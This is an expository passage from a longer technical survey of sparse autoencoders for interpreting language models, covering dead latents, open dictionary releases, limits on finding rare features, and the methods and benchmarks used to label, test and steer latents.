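A latent can stop activating, or "die", because it starts out pointing in a direction that the model rarely uses, or because a large update moves it to where no input activates it. An L1 penalty makes this more likely by pushing activations towards zero before the latents have become useful. Large dictionaries have more dead latents partly because the number of latents grows while only a few can be active on each token. With 2 million latents and 32 active per token, the average latent is active on about one token in 65,000. In a batch of 131,072 tokens, it learns from about two tokens per step.

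Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could die if nothing was done to prevent it. The simpler of the two remedies that helped most is to start with each latent's encoder row pointing in its decoder direction. The latent then becomes active on inputs that contain the direction it adds, so it improves the reconstruction from the beginning and training tends to keep it.

The other remedy is an auxiliary loss, which gives dead latents a task of their own:

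1. Mark a latent as dead if it hasn't been active for 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the error x − x̂ that the ordinary reconstruction leaves.
3. Choose the dead latents with the highest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and use them to reconstruct this error.
4. Add the squared error of this second reconstruction to the loss, with a weight of 1/32.

If the live latents don't capture a concept, its direction remains in the reconstruction error, and a dead latent can learn it. Once that latent's pre-activation is high enough to be in the top k, the latent is no longer dead. The extra step adds only about 10% to the compute, since the encoder has already computed the pre-activations.

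Bricken and colleagues introduced an older remedy, resampling. They paused training at intervals and reset each dead latent to point towards an input that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues resampled four times when training ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 small. On GPT-4 they instead increased the L1 penalty gradually over the first 5% of training. Most of these autoencoders had few dead latents, so neither the problem nor the solution is specific to one type of autoencoder.

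Dead latents are now largely a solved problem for dictionaries of moderate size. The Qwen Team used the auxiliary loss with the same weight and report a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of their dictionaries, which have up to about 131,000 latents. But a latent that activates isn't necessarily meaningful. The usual test, which counts a latent as dead if it is never active in a random sample of 10 million tokens, can also misjudge latents for rare concepts. A latent that is active on one token in 20 million has a 61% chance of being counted as dead even if it works perfectly.

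### Open releases up to 2026

Since 2024, the main public progress has been in covering more models and layers. Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. It covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (McDougall et al.). Most layers have dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents. The residual-stream dictionaries at four layers of each model go up to a million.

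For the chat models, McDougall and colleagues started from the base models' dictionaries and continued training them on conversations made up of real user prompts and Gemma-generated answers. This converges faster than training from scratch, and researchers can compare a latent before and after this further training.

The Qwen Team released Qwen-Scope in 2026. It covers seven models with up to 35 billion parameters, all but one of them base models. Two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Every layer of every model has two dictionaries, for a total of 544. The dictionaries cover only the residual stream.

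In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for the chat versions of three smaller Qwen3 models, at the residual stream and the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. Their release shows where compute starts to limit a smaller project. With 14 Nvidia H20 chips, they covered every layer of the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but so far only the residual stream of the first nine layers of the 8-billion-parameter model.

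Individuals have released dictionaries for other recent models. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing and searching latents, hosts many of them. Its *gpt-oss-20b* page lists Andy Arditi's September 2025 set for OpenAI's open model of that name. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* provides Matryoshka dictionaries for Google's Gemma 4, including one at layer 30 of the 31-billion-parameter model. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-4-E2B* page dates them to June 2026.

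| Release | Language models | Latents per residual-stream dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7B to 35B | 32,000 to 131,000 |
| Arditi | gpt-oss-20b | 131,000 |
| Chanin | Gemma 4, up to 31B | 65,000 to 131,000 |

Small dictionaries now take so little compute that researchers can train them as a by-product. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* describes a set for every layer of three Gemma models, which a few researchers trained with compute left over at the end of a training programme. However, none of the dictionaries in the table is close in size to those of 2024, which had 16 and 34 million latents. Neuronpedia also lists a dictionary from Goodfire for Llama 3.3 70B, but most of the open models it covers are much smaller.

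A dictionary may also need more training when the model changes. *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)* reports the results of applying Chanin's dictionaries for a base version of Gemma 4 to the chat version. Explained variance was −1,008, −268 and −69 at the three layers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average vector. Further training on the chat model's activations raised it to between 0.81 and 0.87. Errors this large are more likely to come from a few extreme activations or a change of scale than from an entirely new set of concepts. In Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, a base-model dictionary fitted the chat model almost as well as the base model. Researchers therefore have to check the fit before reusing a dictionary.

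### Rare concepts

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But in their largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested which concepts get a latent, using 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables). The model was given a short text naming each concept and asked to describe the five most active latents. A person then judged whether any description was specifically about that concept. The paper also counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the autoencoder's training data.

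The more common a concept was, the more likely it was to have its own latent. In each of the three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, with 12 million live latents, this is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. The threshold was similar for all four kinds of concept. This fits Peng and colleagues' recovery principle, which says that a growing dictionary adds features roughly from most to least common.

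By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents, 83 times as many as the largest one for Claude. Training compute would grow faster than the dictionary, because more latents also need more text. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence on GPT-4 grew as the number of latents to the power 0.65. If this held, 83 times as many latents would need 18 times as much text and about 1,500 times as much compute. But the trend can't continue forever, since there would be fewer examples per latent as the dictionary grew. Templeton and colleagues expect the necessary text to grow in proportion to the number of latents if each latent needs a fixed number of examples of its concept. The compute would then grow almost 7,000-fold.

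Because of feature splitting, not all of the additional latents in a larger dictionary would represent new concepts. One latent for San Francisco in Claude's smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries also had latents for new subjects, such as a group about earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest.

An autoencoder may still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could identify together. But someone searching for a rare and dangerous behaviour would have to know which combination to look for. If researchers know which behaviour they want to find, they can train an autoencoder on text in which it is common, which takes less compute than training one with a billion latents.

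### Curved families of features

The argument about rare concepts assumes that once a common feature has a latent, additional latents go to other features. That assumption may be wrong if some features aren't single directions. A model might represent the time of day as a position on a circle, for example, with midnight next to both 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. Researchers call a continuous family like this a feature manifold.

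Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct every point on a circle. A point halfway between up and right needs an activation of 0.71 from both the up and right latents, so its L1 penalty is 1.41λ. A fifth latent pointing at that spot needs an activation of 1, so the penalty is only λ. Adding more latents around the circle therefore keeps lowering the loss, even though they represent nothing new. Because points on the circle occur often, these small reductions in loss may outweigh the benefit of learning a rare feature.

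Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this becomes a serious problem. They assumed that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that the loss on a manifold falls as 1/n^β when n latents represent it. The result depends on which exponent is larger:

- If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, N.
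- If β is less than α, the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents find only five times as many features.

Even one manifold can limit how many features an autoencoder finds. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found just 3 million features. The theory assumes that every latent belongs to one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular spaces, but absorption and overlapping directions violate these assumptions.

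They don't know whether real autoencoders behave this way, and their experiments give some reason for doubt. When they trained autoencoders on points at a fixed distance from the centre of a sphere, the loss kept falling slowly as they added latents, in some cases beyond 10,000. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension. Varying distances are more realistic, because features occur at different strengths.

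A likely explanation is that a latent can't easily pick out a narrow range of directions when vectors vary in length. With a threshold of 0.9, a latent is active on vectors of length 1 within 26 degrees of its direction, and on vectors of length 2 within 63 degrees. Latents meant for neighbouring parts of the circle would then all be active at once, and the saving would disappear.

Michaud and colleagues also checked the first Gemma Scope for latents that point in almost the same direction, as they should if many of them shared a manifold. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. The researchers examined these latents in one dictionary of 262,000 and found that every such neighbour was dead. Manifolds therefore don't seem to take up a large share of the latents in that dictionary. This doesn't rule out the problem in dictionaries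 with tens of millions of latents, where it would be worse according to the theory.

### Storage and human effort

A dictionary with a million latents for the 5,376-dimensional residual stream of Gemma 3 27B has about 11 billion weights, around 40% as many as the model itself. Running its encoder on a token takes about a fifth as many operations as running the entire model. Both figures are for a single layer.

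The activations used to train a sparse autoencoder can take up a lot of storage. Each vector from Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers. At two bytes per number, 500 million vectors from a single layer fill 2.3 terabytes. Google DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes of activations for the first Gemma Scope, nearly 10,000 times as much. Researchers can avoid storing this data by discarding activations after using them, but they then have to run the language model again for each new round of training.

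Training an autoencoder takes little human effort, but the latents it produces are numbered, not named. Spending one minute on each of the 34 million latents in the largest Claude dictionary would take one person about 280 years of full-time work. Language models can write the descriptions instead, which replaces most of the human effort with computation that grows with the number of latents. Someone still has to decide which latents matter and check that their descriptions are right. Templeton and colleagues call exploring features at this scale an important open problem that they did not solve.

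Because of these costs, researchers often consider simpler tools first. McDougall and colleagues note that training a full set of dictionaries is expensive compared with training a classifier on a model's activations to detect one known concept. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team had made basic research on tools like sparse autoencoders a lower priority. A dictionary is easier to justify when many people will use it, or when nobody knows in advance which concepts to look for.

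## Reading and labelling a latent

Templeton and colleagues examined the texts that activate latent 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet and concluded that it responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. A description that fits the activating texts is only a hypothesis until someone tests it on other texts. Even a well-tested description may not show how the latent affects the model's output.

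### Collecting and checking examples

To find activating examples, researchers run the language model and the autoencoder on a large sample of text and record where the latent is active and how strongly. Almost all of the strongest examples for the Golden Gate latent refer to the bridge, but the latent also responds weakly to similar bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Reading only the strongest examples would therefore show its central meaning but not its range.

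A description can fail to match a latent's activity in two ways. The latent may be active on text that doesn't fit the description (a false alarm), which suggests the description is too narrow. Or it may be inactive on text that does fit (a miss), which suggests the description is too broad.

To check for false alarms, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activating examples on a scale from 0 to 3. A 0 meant the description was irrelevant to the text, and a 3 meant it clearly matched the words that activated the latent. Ratings were high for strong activations and lower for weak ones. A weak activation might mean the model is less sure the concept is present, or it might come from interference between overlapping directions. The description may also be slightly wrong.

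Misses are harder to measure, because researchers need texts about the concept that they chose without using the latent's activations. As a basic check, the team used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the Golden Gate Bridge in six languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. The Golden Gate latent had a higher average activation than any other latent in the dictionary on all six sentences. It also responded to pictures of the bridge.

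Researchers can also write texts that distinguish between competing descriptions. Another latent was active on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in a Python program, so it might have represented Python errors, spelling mistakes or code errors in general. It was also active on the same mistake in two other programming languages and on a division by zero, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence, which supports the description "code errors in general".

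### Automated descriptions

To label a whole dictionary, researchers give each latent's examples to a language model, called the explainer, and ask it for a short description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 passages of 32 tokens for each latent, with marks around the active tokens.

The explainer's descriptions depend on which passages it is given. When it was given only the strongest examples, its descriptions were specific but often didn't fit weaker activations. Examples from the whole range of activations led to descriptions that covered more of the latent's activity but were sometimes too vague. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines the two, with up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*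 (2025) also gives the explainer ten documents in which the latent is inactive.

An explainer can also test and revise its own descriptions. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that writes 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, runs them through the model, and changes the description if the results don't fit. The first description of one Gemma 2 latent was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting. After testing, the agent found that the text also had to be in informal French to activate the latent.

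A revised description ranked best for 83% of 60 latents with Claude 4 Sonnet, and for 64% of 1,600 latents with GPT-4o mini. However, each original description competed with four revised ones, so a revised description would win 80% of the time by chance. The French example is better evidence for revision than these percentages.

### Detection, fuzzing and simulation

A second language model, the scorer, tests each description on new text, usually in one of three ways:

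- In detection, the scorer decides which whole passages activate the latent.
- In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether these are the tokens that activate the latent.
- In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the latent responds to every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose we test three descriptions of it by detection, using ten passages that activate the latent and ten that don't. Of the activating passages, six contain "don't stop" and four contain "won't stop". We could choose the inactive passages at random, in which case probably none contains "stop", or choose harder ones that use "stop" in other ways, as in "bus stop".

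The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of active passages and the percentage of inactive passages that the scorer gets right. The figures are for a hypothetical scorer that applies each description perfectly.

| Description | Correct on active passages | Score with random inactive passages | Score with harder inactive passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 10 of 10 | 100% | 50% |
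| "stop" after "don't" | 6 of 10 | 80% | 80% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% |

The description "stop" is too broad, but it gets a perfect score when the passages where the latent is inactive are chosen at random. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds passages where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar decoder direction is active.

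Fuzzing can also overrate a broad description. In "please don't stop the music", the scorer has to accept a mark on "stop" and reject one on "music", and the description "stop" is enough to do both. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score, because a description that names the right token but not the right context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

In simulation, a scorer given the description "stop" would predict equal activity on both uses of the word in "They don't stop at the bus stop", but the latent is active only on the first. If each word is one token, the correlation between predicted and actual activity is 0.65, compared with 1 for the correct description. The broad description would score above 0.65 on a longer text that seldom used "stop" in other ways.

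Simulation takes so much computation that researchers have often run it on very little text. Cunningham and colleagues used 640 tokens per latent. A random sample of that size would rarely contain a strong activation, so they chose half of the text fragments from those that strongly activated the latent. We can learn little about weak activations from scores on such samples.

Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so all three are useful but imperfect substitutes for human judgement. A high score also doesn't show that the language model uses the latent, since random controls can score nearly as well.

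### Descriptions in other languages

Test passages usually come from the same kind of text as the activating examples, so a good score may not carry over to other text. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested Neuronpedia descriptions of latents in Gemma 3 27B. The latents tested had descriptions about content and were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation of it.

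At layer 53, these latents missed 7.3% of reworded English sentences but 30.1% of Serbian translations. People write Serbian in two alphabets, and the latents missed 34.6% of the sentences in Cyrillic and 25.6% of the same sentences in Latin letters. The latents' descriptions included no sign of these gaps. For example, a latent at layer 40 described as "Olympic athletes" missed a sentence about a Polish skier when it was in Serbian Cyrillic.

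The comparison between languages favours English, because Karne chose latents that were active on the English originals. This selection doesn't explain the difference between the two alphabets. Where a latent was inactive, a more general one may have been active instead, so the model may still have represented the concept. Even so, researchers can't assume that other latents work across languages as well as the Golden Gate latent does.

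### The cost of labelling a dictionary

Writing descriptions is cheap, but testing them costs much more. Paulo and colleagues estimated costs in 2024 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 100 test passages per latent. Scaled to a million latents, their figures are:

| Task | Cost per million latents |
|---|---|
| Writing descriptions | $200 |
| Detection | $5,880 |
| Fuzzing | $6,760 |
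| Simulation, all tokens at once | $36,000 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $187,000 |

Scoring with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about ten times as much. The cheaper form of simulation also requires the scorer's probabilities for the tokens in its prompt, which providers of the best closed models didn't supply.

In 2026, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent, which tests and revises its descriptions, cost about $0.006 per latent with GPT-4o mini and less than $0.13 with frontier models. At those rates, describing the 12 million live latents in the largest Claude dictionary would cost between about $72,000 and $1.6 million. One-shot descriptions without tests would cost about $2,400 at the 2024 price.

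### Testing what a latent does

The scores above measure whether a description predicts when a latent is active. Researchers use three other tests to learn how the latent affects the model's output.

The test that takes the least compute is to multiply a latent's decoder direction by the unembedding, the matrix that turns the model's final vector into token scores. This requires no text, and the result shows which tokens the latent directly makes more or less likely. EleutherAI tried it on a Pythia latent that was active on various function words and punctuation marks. The explainer found no pattern in the examples, but the tokens that the latent promoted most included "her", "she" and "herself". The test doesn't account for how later layers use the direction, so a latent may still affect the output even if its list of tokens looks meaningless.

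Another test is ablation, which removes a latent's contribution from the residual stream by setting its activation to zero. Templeton and colleagues had Claude complete a sentence naming the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They measured how much removing each latent reduced the probability of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The largest effects came from latents for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers.

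The most active latents often did not have the largest effects. The California latent was the 97th most active on the prompt, and only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects. When the sentence was about the team's biggest rival instead, the Bryant and Lakers latents still had the largest effects, but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps.

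Ablation shows that a latent's contribution affects a particular answer. A small effect is harder to interpret, because other latents may carry the same information. Ablation is also slow, since every latent needs its own run of the model. A faster estimate, called attribution, uses the gradient of the difference between the two answers' scores:

attribution = activation × (gradient · decoder direction)

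One backward pass gives the gradient at every token, which is enough to estimate the effects of all the latents. In the case studies, these estimates, called attributions, had a correlation of 0.8 with the effects of ablation.

The third test, steering, adds a multiple of the decoder direction to the residual stream or holds the latent at a chosen activation. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate latent at ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the description fits the latent's effect, because the researchers derived the description from texts that activate the latent, then steered the model in a conversation that didn't. But the activation was ten times higher than any observed, so the result doesn't show what the direction does in ordinary use. Paulo and colleagues add that a strong enough intervention can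 make any latent look interpretable by forcing the model to produce the same output every time. They therefore compare interventions that change the model's predictions by equal amounts.

Steering also has side effects. Conmy and Nanda of Google DeepMind steered GPT-2 XL and measured how often it used the intended vocabulary and how much worse it became at predicting ordinary text. A single anger latent gave a better trade-off between the two than an existing method that subtracts the activations for "Calm" from those for "Anger". But for weddings, a combination of latents that looked relevant did worse than the existing method.

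One cause of side effects is that decoder directions overlap, so adding one direction partly adds others. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compares two latents and finds that the one with more close neighbours pushed the model past a threshold for refusing requests at a much lower steering strength. The model's own training can also interfere. When Templeton and colleagues held a latent for hatred and slurs at 20 times its maximum, Claude alternated between writing racist text and condemning itself for it. Researchers disagree about whether steering with latents works better than simpler methods. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that it can.

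### Why activity and effect can differ

Whether a latent is active depends on the encoder, but what it adds to the residual stream depends on its decoder direction. Later layers may also use a concept in the text to predict quite different words. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. The effect is easy to describe, but the latent is active where such a word is likely to come next, so describing the texts would mean explaining everything that leads the model to expect the word.

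*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores each latent on how well it captures patterns in the input and, separately, on how directly it influences the output. In two Gemma 2 models, latents with high output scores steered the text more effectively, so the output score can help in choosing which latents to steer with. A latent with a high input score but a low output score had little effect.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) study both sides of a latent using only the weights of the autoencoder and the language model. Two of their calculations concern attention. Each attention head computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" for every token it can attend to, and takes more information from tokens whose keys match the query.

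| Part of the latent | Weights in the language model | What the product estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder row | Token embeddings | Which input tokens activate the latent |
| Decoder direction | Unembedding | Which output tokens it promotes |
| Decoder direction | Next layer's query weights | How it changes which tokens the current token attends to |
| Decoder direction | Next layer's key weights | How it changes the attention that later tokens pay to this one |

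Across the layers of Gemma 2 9B, about 26% of latents promoted a group of closely related tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "cold". The percentage depends on the cut-offs, which the researchers set by inspecting examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no latents in the first layers promoted such a group, but more than half did in the last layer. Many of the early latents instead matched groups of input tokens.

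Liu and Deng checked these results by ablation. They compared each latent that promoted a coherent group of tokens with one that was active on the same token and had a decoder direction of similar length. Removing the first kind changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model. For the comparison latents, the median was at most 0.13.

Other latents mainly affected attention. Measured by the median in each test, removing latents that the weights linked to a focused query changed the relevant attention at least 43 times as much as removing comparison latents, and removing latents with influential keys changed it at least nine times as much. A latent with confusing examples and meaningless output tokens may therefore still help determine where information goes in the model.

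The weights show a latent's direct effects on the output and on the next layer's attention, but not what MLP blocks or later attention layers do with it. The ablation tests used the text that activated each latent most strongly, so they may not show how it behaves on other text. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes that steering's effects can vary with context and sometimes go against the intended direction, so a latent needs testing on more than one kind of prompt.

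### Searching a dictionary

Researchers usually have a question about a concept or behaviour and need to find the relevant latents among thousands or millions. They can search the written descriptions for a word, but this misses latents with poor descriptions. Templeton and colleagues used several other methods:

- They gave the model a prompt about the concept and looked at the most active latents. On "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", these included the Golden Gate latent, one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for famous landmarks.
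- They used sets of prompts and kept only the latents that were active on all the relevant ones and inactive on the others. To find latents for a picture of the bridge, for example, they excluded those that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift.
- They looked for latents with similar decoder directions. Neighbours of the Golden Gate latent include ones for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other places in San Francisco.
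- They ranked latents by attribution, which can find important ones that are only weakly active, such as the California latent.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent compares prompts automatically. Given a request such as "find features selective for Spanish text", it assembles groups of prompts and tests whether each latent is more active on one group than on the others. It has to correct for the number of tests, because about 800 of 16,384 latents unrelated to Spanish would pass a 5% significance test by chance. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps 0.2% to 4% of them.

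These methods require knowing what to look for. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) supports open-ended exploration with a map of 36,864 latents from SmolLM2, a small open model. The map places latents with similar descriptions close together and lets users zoom in from broad groups to single latents. In a group about punctuation, for example, Marcílio-Jr and Eler found a rare latent for dashes and list markers.

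The map uses the descriptions, so it includes their mistakes. Several descriptions mention double angle brackets, which the researchers' prompt put around active tokens. In those cases, the explainer probably described the brackets instead of the text.

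## Testing whether the features belong to the model

A latent may have an accurate description and a clear effect on the output without matching any feature of the language model. Nobody has a list of a model's features to check against, so researchers use indirect measures of an autoencoder's quality. Several papers from 2026 tested these measures and found that some barely distinguish a fully trained autoencoder from a partly random one.

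### The standard measures

Explained variance compares the squared error of the reconstruction with the error of always guessing the average activation vector x̄:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

The measure treats errors in all directions alike, although the language model may depend on some directions much more than on others.

The rise in the model's prediction error when the reconstruction replaces the activation takes this into account, but its size is hard to judge without a comparison. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites a test in which reconstruction errors harmed the model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. The gap disappeared when later tests used differences between two real activation vectors as the random changes.

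Neither measure examines individual latents, so a dictionary whose latents all mix several features can do well on both. In sparse probing, researchers test individual latents against a concept such as French text. They find the latent whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept, then train a simple classifier on that latent alone or on the few that differ most. High accuracy means a few latents carry the information. But a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents may contain one that tracks the concept by chance, and the test doesn't show whether the model uses it.

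Targeted editing tests whether changing latents changes the model's output in the intended way. In RAVEL, researchers encode the token "Paris", replace some of its latent activations with those for "Tokyo", and decode the result back into the residual stream. The edit succeeds if the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages the results for the intended change and for the preservation of other facts. Because researchers train a mask to choose which latents to swap, a good score doesn't show that any single latent represents a country.

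SAEBench combines these measures with automated interpretability scores, two more tests that delete latents, and checks for particular flaws such as absorption. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) calls SAEBench the de facto standard.

### The unexplained remainder

Engels and colleagues studied what the reconstruction misses, which they call "dark matter", in public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. If a dictionary has no latent for some feature, the error x − x̂ should contain that feature's direction whenever the feature is present. A matrix applied to x should then predict part of the error. The best matrix predicted 15% to 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the dictionary. Shrinkage can't explain most of this, because it would make the predicted error parallel to x, and the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

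The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, as expected if it consists largely of missing features. The other part, called nonlinear error, stayed about the same size in the middle layers examined when L0 was held constant. Searching for better latent activations hardly reduced it. Larger autoencoders also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

The researchers trained a new autoencoder on each part to see whether the two differ in kind. The autoencoder trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower for interpretability. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that the nonlinear error contains fewer features that a larger dictionary could still learn.

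When the researchers added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the language model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. An analysis based only on latents therefore omits information that the model uses. If the nonlinear error stays constant in still larger dictionaries, it would help explain the floor in Gao and colleagues' scaling law. This is an extrapolation, however, and the nonlinear error did shrink somewhat in some layers outside the middle.

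### Autoencoders with random parts

If a measure shows that an autoencoder has learned a model's features, an autoencoder that is unable to learn them should score much lower. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. Alongside ordinary autoencoders, they trained three controls on the same data:

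- The frozen-decoder control keeps its decoder directions at random values. Training adjusts only the encoder.
- The frozen-encoder control keeps its encoder directions random, so chance largely determines which inputs activate each latent. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
- The soft-frozen control lets each decoder direction move, but only within about 37 degrees of its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).

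The table shows the results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Guessing would score 0.50 on the probing test.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

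The paper's headline comparison uses the best control for each measure. These controls scored 0.69 against the trained autoencoder's 0.72 for probing, 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, and 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one, and no single control matched the trained autoencoder on every measure. Across layers, models and types of autoencoder, the trained version explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and was significantly better in 21 for probing and 20 for editing. With only three runs of each version, the comparisons may have missed some real differences.

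The controls are also less random than they sound. Probing and interpretability scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The frozen-decoder control has a fully trained encoder, so its good probing score is not surprising. In the soft-frozen control, a direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a feature's direction. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so training can move the control's directions much closer to the features. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that this control has almost no chance of matching an arbitrary feature closely, but a partial match may be enough for these tests.

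The frozen encoder, the strictest control for probing, did worse. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Even so, its best single latent classified 64% of examples correctly. The researchers' explanation is that among tens of thousands of random latents, some will track any given concept.

The editing test has a different weakness, which is that an edit that changes nothing gets about half of the maximum score because it preserves all the other facts. One control on Llama-3-8B reproduced none of the variation in the activations, yet it scored 0.485, against 0.527 for the trained autoencoder, so the test barely distinguishes a working autoencoder from a broken one at that layer.

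These results mainly count against the measures. Korznikov and colleagues call them a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. One observation does concern the autoencoders. A JumpReLU autoencoder explained 80% of the variance after 5% of training and 86% by the end, but at the 5% point most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. Most of the gain in reconstruction therefore came before most directions had moved far, so high explained variance is weak evidence that the directions are right.

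### Recovering known features

Artificial data allow a direct test because researchers choose the features. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 random feature directions, with an average of 20 features in each vector. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. In a more realistic version, the rarest features appeared about once in 300,000 inputs and the most common about once in 16. All four types then explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%. They found almost only the most common ones,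 as Peng and colleagues' recovery principle would predict.

The failure in the simpler version is more damaging, because TopK's success proves that the data contained enough information. But 3,200 features in 100 dimensions is very crowded. With 20 features present, interference from the others is typically about half as large as a feature's own signal. For 160 equally strong random features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, it would be about a quarter. In the less crowded data of Choi and colleagues, ordinary autoencoders did well with 3,072 features but not with 12,288. Whether autoencoders recover the features in artificial data thus depends heavily on how many there are and how often they occur, and nobody knows which settings resemble a real model.

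*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) proposes a standard set of artificial data to make such tests comparable. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 present at a time. Two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a narrow feature can appear only with its broader parent and never with the parent's other children. Features also vary in frequency and are weakly correlated. The recommended autoencoder has only 4,096 latents, because real dictionaries are probably also too small for all of a model's features. Training one takes less than 20 minutes on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

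The researchers compared five types of autoencoder, treating each latent as a detector for the feature whose direction it matched best. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best detectors, with an F1 score of up to about 0.88, although they reconstructed the data poorly. Simple classifiers trained on the activations with the correct labels reached 0.97, so the activations contained information that the autoencoders missed. No type recovered the features perfectly, even though the features were directions by design. Critics often blame the failures of sparse autoencoders on the assumption that features are directions, but that can't explain the failures here.

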